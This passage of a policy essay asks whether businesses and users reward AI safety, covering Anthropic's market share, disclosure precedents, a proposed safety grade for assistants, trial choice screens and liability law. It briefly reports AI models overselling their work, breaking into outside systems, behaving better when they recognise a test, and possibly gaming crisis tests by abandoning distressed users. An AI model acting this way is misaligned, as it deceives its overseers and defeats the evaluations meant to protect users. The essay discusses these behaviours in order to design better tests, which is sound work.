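Anthropic is the best case for the view that businesses reward safety. It advertises its caution, and about 80% of its revenue comes from business customers, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 and put Anthropic's share of large companies' spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023, as reported in Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026, Anthropic also passed OpenAI in the number of Ramp's customers that paid each company.

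Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page for investors, argues that Anthropic's published safety research and unusual governance have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes this structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Companies in regulated industries may well find this structure reassuring. In defence, however, Anthropic's limits on military use led the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk.

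Even Inter Capital puts coding first among Claude's selling points. In the Menlo survey, Anthropic had 54% of spending on coding. How much of Anthropic's overall lead this explains depends on coding's share of total spending. If that share was half, Anthropic had 26% of everything else, which would be a strong position. If it was 72%, the share of AI spending that Kharazian traces to engineering teams in October 2026, Anthropic had only about 4% of the rest. The 72% figure comes from a different sample and a later date, but it shows that coding could account for nearly all of Anthropic's lead.

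Coding can also explain why customers stay. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is so embedded in how customers test, release and check their software that a better rival model would not easily displace it. Customers who chose Claude for its skill could then stay for years, even if it became less safe.

Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 also supports the coding explanation. Revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, a modest increase by its own standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to models that compared less well with OpenAI's, and also mentions problems with how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model. If customers chose Anthropic mainly for safety, weaker models should have mattered less, since it still led the safety index in July. But Anthropic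 also disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems, so some customers may have had safety reasons to hesitate.

Safety and skill are hard to separate in an agent that writes code. A company that wants an agent not to delete its files, leak its passwords or lie about test results is asking for safety, even if it calls it reliability. Anthropic doesn't clearly lead on all of these, since Redwood Research found Anthropic's models more likely to oversell their work than OpenAI's Codex.

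Customer service teams may provide a better test of whether businesses will pay for safety. Their share of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, they put a chatbot in front of the public and suffer when it misbehaves, and they have less need for a model that excels at programming. Kharazian expects them to favour cheaper and faster models over the most capable ones. If they instead pay extra for a model with fewer serious failures, that would be much stronger evidence that businesses will pay for safety than Anthropic's success with programmers is.

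## Measures that could make user choice count for more

Governments, consumer groups and device makers could make it easier for people to choose a safer assistant. Each measure they could take addresses only some of the obstacles that keep people who notice a safety difference from switching.

| Measure | What it improves | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Safety ratings and disclosure | More users can see a difference | Users who enjoy the riskier behaviour or never think of switching |
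| Supervised trials of a rival | More users know an alternative | Failures too rare to appear in a short trial |
| Limits on defaults and placement deals | Users can move more easily | Users who do not know which assistant is safer |
| Liability, safety standards and incident reports | Developers have a reason to prevent harm even if no user reacts | Harm that nobody can trace or foresee |

Improving one condition can weaken another. In the earlier example, a developer had $13.2 million a year at stake because only 5% of attentive users could see a safety gap. A rating that raised this to 50% would put $132 million a year at stake if 20% of the users who saw the gap still left. But people who read a grade may care less than people who noticed the problem themselves. If only 2% of them left, the developer would again have $13.2 million at stake.

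### Restaurants, cars and apps

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers their scores. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

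Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Because inspections came at random times, some restaurants got their cards months before others, which let the researchers compare their revenue. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and lowered it by 1% at C-grade ones. Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points.

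Higher scores might have meant cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors. Jin and Leslie favoured the first explanation because hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) challenged this result using 26 years of hospital data instead of five. Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak before the grades began. As it faded, admissions also fell in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, and the original method produced the same apparent effect there.

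In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers rewarded an A, but whether fewer people fell ill is much less certain.

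Where customers see a grade also matters. When the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores in San Francisco, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut those intentions by a further 9%. An AI grade would probably affect users' choices more in an app store or on a sign-up page than in a report.

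There is better evidence that crash-test ratings have saved lives. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, began testing what happens when the front corner of a car hits a barrier. About 10% of the first vehicles it tested were rated "good" and 40% "poor". By 2023 nearly all were rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). In real frontal crashes, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjustments for the vehicle's weight and type and for who was driving.

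But the test covered only the driver's side. *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when IIHS ran the crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4, which Toyota had visibly strengthened only on the driver's side, would have been rated poor. IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017, and nearly all vehicles now pass that as well. *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* explains that IIHS later had to change another test because front seats had become safer than back seats for belted passengers in newer cars.

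Crash ratings also show how a grade can affect people who did not buy the product. A heavier car protects its occupants better but does more damage to whatever it hits. IIHS and other raters compare cars as if they all weighed the same. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) estimates that if ratings counted weight, manufacturers would make new cars heavier. A grade that measured only how well AI assistants served their users could likewise reward an assistant for helping a fraudster.

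Privacy labels are the closest precedent in software. Since December 2020, Apple has made app developers fill in a standard label listing the data they collect. *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) compared iPhone apps with the Android versions of the same apps, which had no labels at the time. After a label appeared, weekly iPhone downloads fell by 14% on average relative to Android. The fall was more than twice as large for apps that tracked people as for apps that did not. Apple also restricted tracking for advertising on iPhones in 2021, which made it harder for developers to find new customers there and may account for some of the fall.

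The labels had less effect on popular, mature apps with a large market share, perhaps because users saw no good substitute. This suggests that a label may not discipline the market leader.

Many of the labels also seem to be wrong, because Apple does not check them. In *Honesty is the Best Policy*, Ali, Balash and colleagues (2024) used language models to compare labels with the privacy policies of almost 475,000 apps. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, 97% had a policy that indicated otherwise. Some developers had copied a template or misunderstood Apple's definitions. Users have trouble with the labels too. In *I would not install an app with this label*, participants struggled with terms such as "identifiers" and "linked".

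### When disclosure works

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed scores of studies and found that sellers often do not reveal their quality unless forced to. Makers of fatty salad dressings, for example, left the fat content off their labels until American law required it. In theory, the best seller should publish its results to stand out, the second best should then do the same to avoid looking average, and so on until only the worst is silent, a process economists call unravelling. Unravelling depends on customers treating silence as a bad sign, but customers who never look for the information do not notice that it is missing.

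Dranove and Jin found that people respond to ratings that are easy to find and understand and that tell them something they did not already believe. Even then, few people may switch. When retired US government employees received ratings of their health plans, the ratings led only 0.7% to change their choice. If a safety rating led the same share of an assistant's 100 million users to leave, the developer would lose $14 million a year, assuming an annual margin of $20 per user.

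Disclosure sometimes works even when customers cannot leave. After a 1996 law required water suppliers to tell customers about contaminants, larger suppliers in Massachusetts that had to mail reports to every household reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Most households have only one water supplier, so complaints and embarrassment probably mattered more than lost customers. By contrast, publishing American schools' test results had no effect by itself, but scores rose in states that held schools accountable for their results.

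Firms also learn to improve their scores instead of their products. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. The rates adjusted imperfectly for how ill patients were, so hospitals had a reason to turn away the riskiest cases. Health outcomes worsened for sicker patients. In Chicago, teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

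Compulsory disclosure may discourage firms from looking for problems. A drug company that has to publish every side effect it finds might run fewer studies. AI developers would face the same temptation, so a disclosure rule would need to specify which tests and searches they must carry out.

### Designing a safety grade for assistants

A grade could most easily cover harm to users. Testers could measure how often an assistant supports a delusion, gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer, claims to have finished work it has not done, or mishandles a simulated crisis. They could also record how many hours an expert needs to get past the assistant's safeguards. The grade could not yet cover concealed misalignment.

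A single overall grade can hide what a buyer needs to know. The Future of Life Institute averages six areas to get each company's overall grade. In July 2026, Meta came fourth overall with a D+ but got a D- for current harms, below the C- that both Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai received. A parent would probably care most about current harms. But General Motors employees who received several ratings of their health plans responded to the overall score and ignored the details, according to Dranove and Jin. A reasonable compromise would be one simple grade for how well an assistant protects its user, with a separate pass or fail for safeguards that protect other people.

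Testers can find failures that users would almost never see. If a simulated conversation costs five cents to run and score, testers could run 107,000 of them for $5,350 per assistant. A keen user would need 29 years to have that many. Making simulated users behave like real ones is harder, especially over several weeks.

Choosing the testers is also difficult. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, so the agencies have a reason to rate them generously. Competition between agencies can make this worse, because issuers can choose the most lenient one. An AI regulator could instead charge every developer a fee and assign testers at random, or insurers could pay for the tests, as they do for car crash tests.

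Government inspectors have weaknesses too. *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places and criticised how grading worked in practice. Inspectors in New York differed so much that the grades there were unreliable. American nuclear inspectors also varied widely in how likely they were to detect violations, and they detected far more after the Three Mile Island accident.

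A safety grade for AI would go out of date much faster than one for a car. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and published its grades in July. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. If testing takes six weeks and a model is the default for four months, users have no current grade for about a third of those months.

Testing models before release would close this gap, but it would also give the developer time to train away the specific failures testers found. Small updates can matter too. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions in one night when it withdrew the flattering version known as HH. A grade should therefore name the version it covers and expire when the developer substantially changes the model, with spot checks between such changes.

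Some developers would train for the test, and some models might behave better if they recognised that they were being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when told that a task was part of a benchmark. Similarly, Volkswagen deliberately programmed millions of diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. AI testers could use ordinary customer accounts, keep their questions secret and replace them often. They could also compare test results with a random sample of real conversations, if users agreed and the testers protected their privacy.

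An assistant could also improve its score for handling crises by ending the conversation whenever someone sounds distressed, much as a hospital in the heart-surgery example can improve its death rate by refusing very ill patients. To prevent this, testers would have to count an abandoned user as a failure. A developer graded only in English might neglect every other language, just as carmakers strengthened the side that IIHS tested.

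### A trial before the choice

Unlike a rating, a delayed choice screen reaches people who would never look for an alternative. A phone would use a rival assistant for, say, the first two weeks and then ask its owner to choose. In the search simulation by Allcott and colleagues, this approach reduced Google's lead and left users little worse off, but no regulator seems to have tried it with assistants.

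Bing was the obvious rival to try in search, but with assistants a regulator would have to decide which one each person gets, and a poor choice could do harm. Suppose 10 million people each have ten conversations a day for two weeks with the more dangerous assistant from the earlier comparison, which fails seriously once in 10,000 conversations. They would suffer about 140,000 serious failures, rather than the 14,000 they would suffer with the safer one. Most people would see no failure, so many would keep the dangerous assistant afterwards.

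Only assistants that had passed a minimum safety test should therefore be eligible. Even then, the trial could favour flattering assistants, which most people chose in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. The regulator could counter this by showing people, before they choose, how each assistant responded to the same few prompts, such as a request for an opinion on a bad business plan.

People who rely on their phone's usual assistant to send messages or read the screen aloud may find that the rival does these tasks badly, so users should be able to end the trial early. A trial also gives another company two weeks of private conversations, which it should have to delete if the user switches back. A small developer might struggle to pay for the computing that millions of temporary users need.

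If phones assigned the eligible assistants at random, the trial could be used to compare them as well as to win customers. The groups of users would be alike on average, so a higher rate of complaints or medical emergencies in one group would be good evidence against its assistant. Ten million users averaging ten conversations a day would have 1.4 billion in two weeks, far more than are needed to compare rates of rare failures.

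A trial on a phone would mostly challenge the phone's built-in assistant, such as Gemini. ChatGPT's users could keep using its app throughout the trial.

Limits on placement deals could support the trial by preventing a developer from buying back the default position afterwards. These limits would do more for safety if they allowed a developer to pay for a default only after passing the same minimum test. The developer in the earlier example that won the bidding by spending less on safety would first have to show that its assistant was safe enough. Tools for moving an assistant's saved memories to a new one would help people switch to the assistant they chose.

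### Rules that work when users notice nothing

Liability, safety standards and incident reporting can change what a developer does even if no customers leave. Voluntary commitments have become a weaker substitute for these measures. Axios reported in July that AI companies' safety commitments had begun to erode before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

Liability makes the developer pay for harm, including harm to people who are not its customers. The safeguard discussed earlier cost $200 million a year and prevented $550 million of harm. If victims could recover 40% of their losses from the developer, adding the safeguard would save it $220 million in liability, which is more than the safeguard costs. If they could recover only 30%, it would save $165 million and might not add the safeguard.

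Lawsuits can also inform the market, because courts can make companies hand over internal documents that no customer would otherwise see. But cases take years, many settle in private, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars.

A new EU directive on product liability, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, will make it easier to sue AI developers. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people do not have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not a purely financial loss from bad advice.

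Standards aim to prevent harm before anyone has to sue. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's annual revenue is roughly $50 billion, so 3% would be about $1.5 billion.

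California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect. These laws may not last in their present form, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

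Incident reports let a regulator see patterns that no single user could, but at present they do much less for customers. California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it without naming the companies, so customers will not be able to use them to choose an assistant. However, developers may report more openly if they do not expect bad publicity. As a compromise, the summaries could name each company after a delay and state how widely people used its model, so that readers could compare incident rates.

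### The costs of measuring safety

Rules and ratings can protect the incumbents they are meant to discipline. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. OpenAI, with 1.2 billion users, would pay less than two cents per user, while a rival with five million users would pay $4 per user, a fifth of its margin if it made $20 on each. Dranove and Jin describe how stricter disclosure rules pushed the smaller companies out of a small American stock market.

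California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects small companies, but a small company can also release a dangerous model. Public funding for tests would reduce the burden on small companies without exempting anyone.

Ratings can also help newcomers. Many people believe that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. A careful but little-known AI developer has more to gain from a trusted grade than OpenAI does.

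A more serious objection is that developers may neglect whatever the grade doesn't measure. When the US government began publishing some measures of nursing-home quality, homes shifted effort towards them. The published measures did not improve significantly, and the unpublished ones got worse. An AI developer might similarly move researchers from searching for hidden aims in its models, which the grade doesn't measure, to polishing the models' answers in simulated crises, which it does. Customers would see better grades while the chance of a catastrophe rose.

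Even without a reliable score for hidden aims, regulators could require developers to check their models for them and let outside experts inspect that work. The experts could be given access to internal records and the power to delay a release. Their judgements would be uncertain and hard to turn into a letter grade, so they would be more useful to a regulator than to someone choosing an app.
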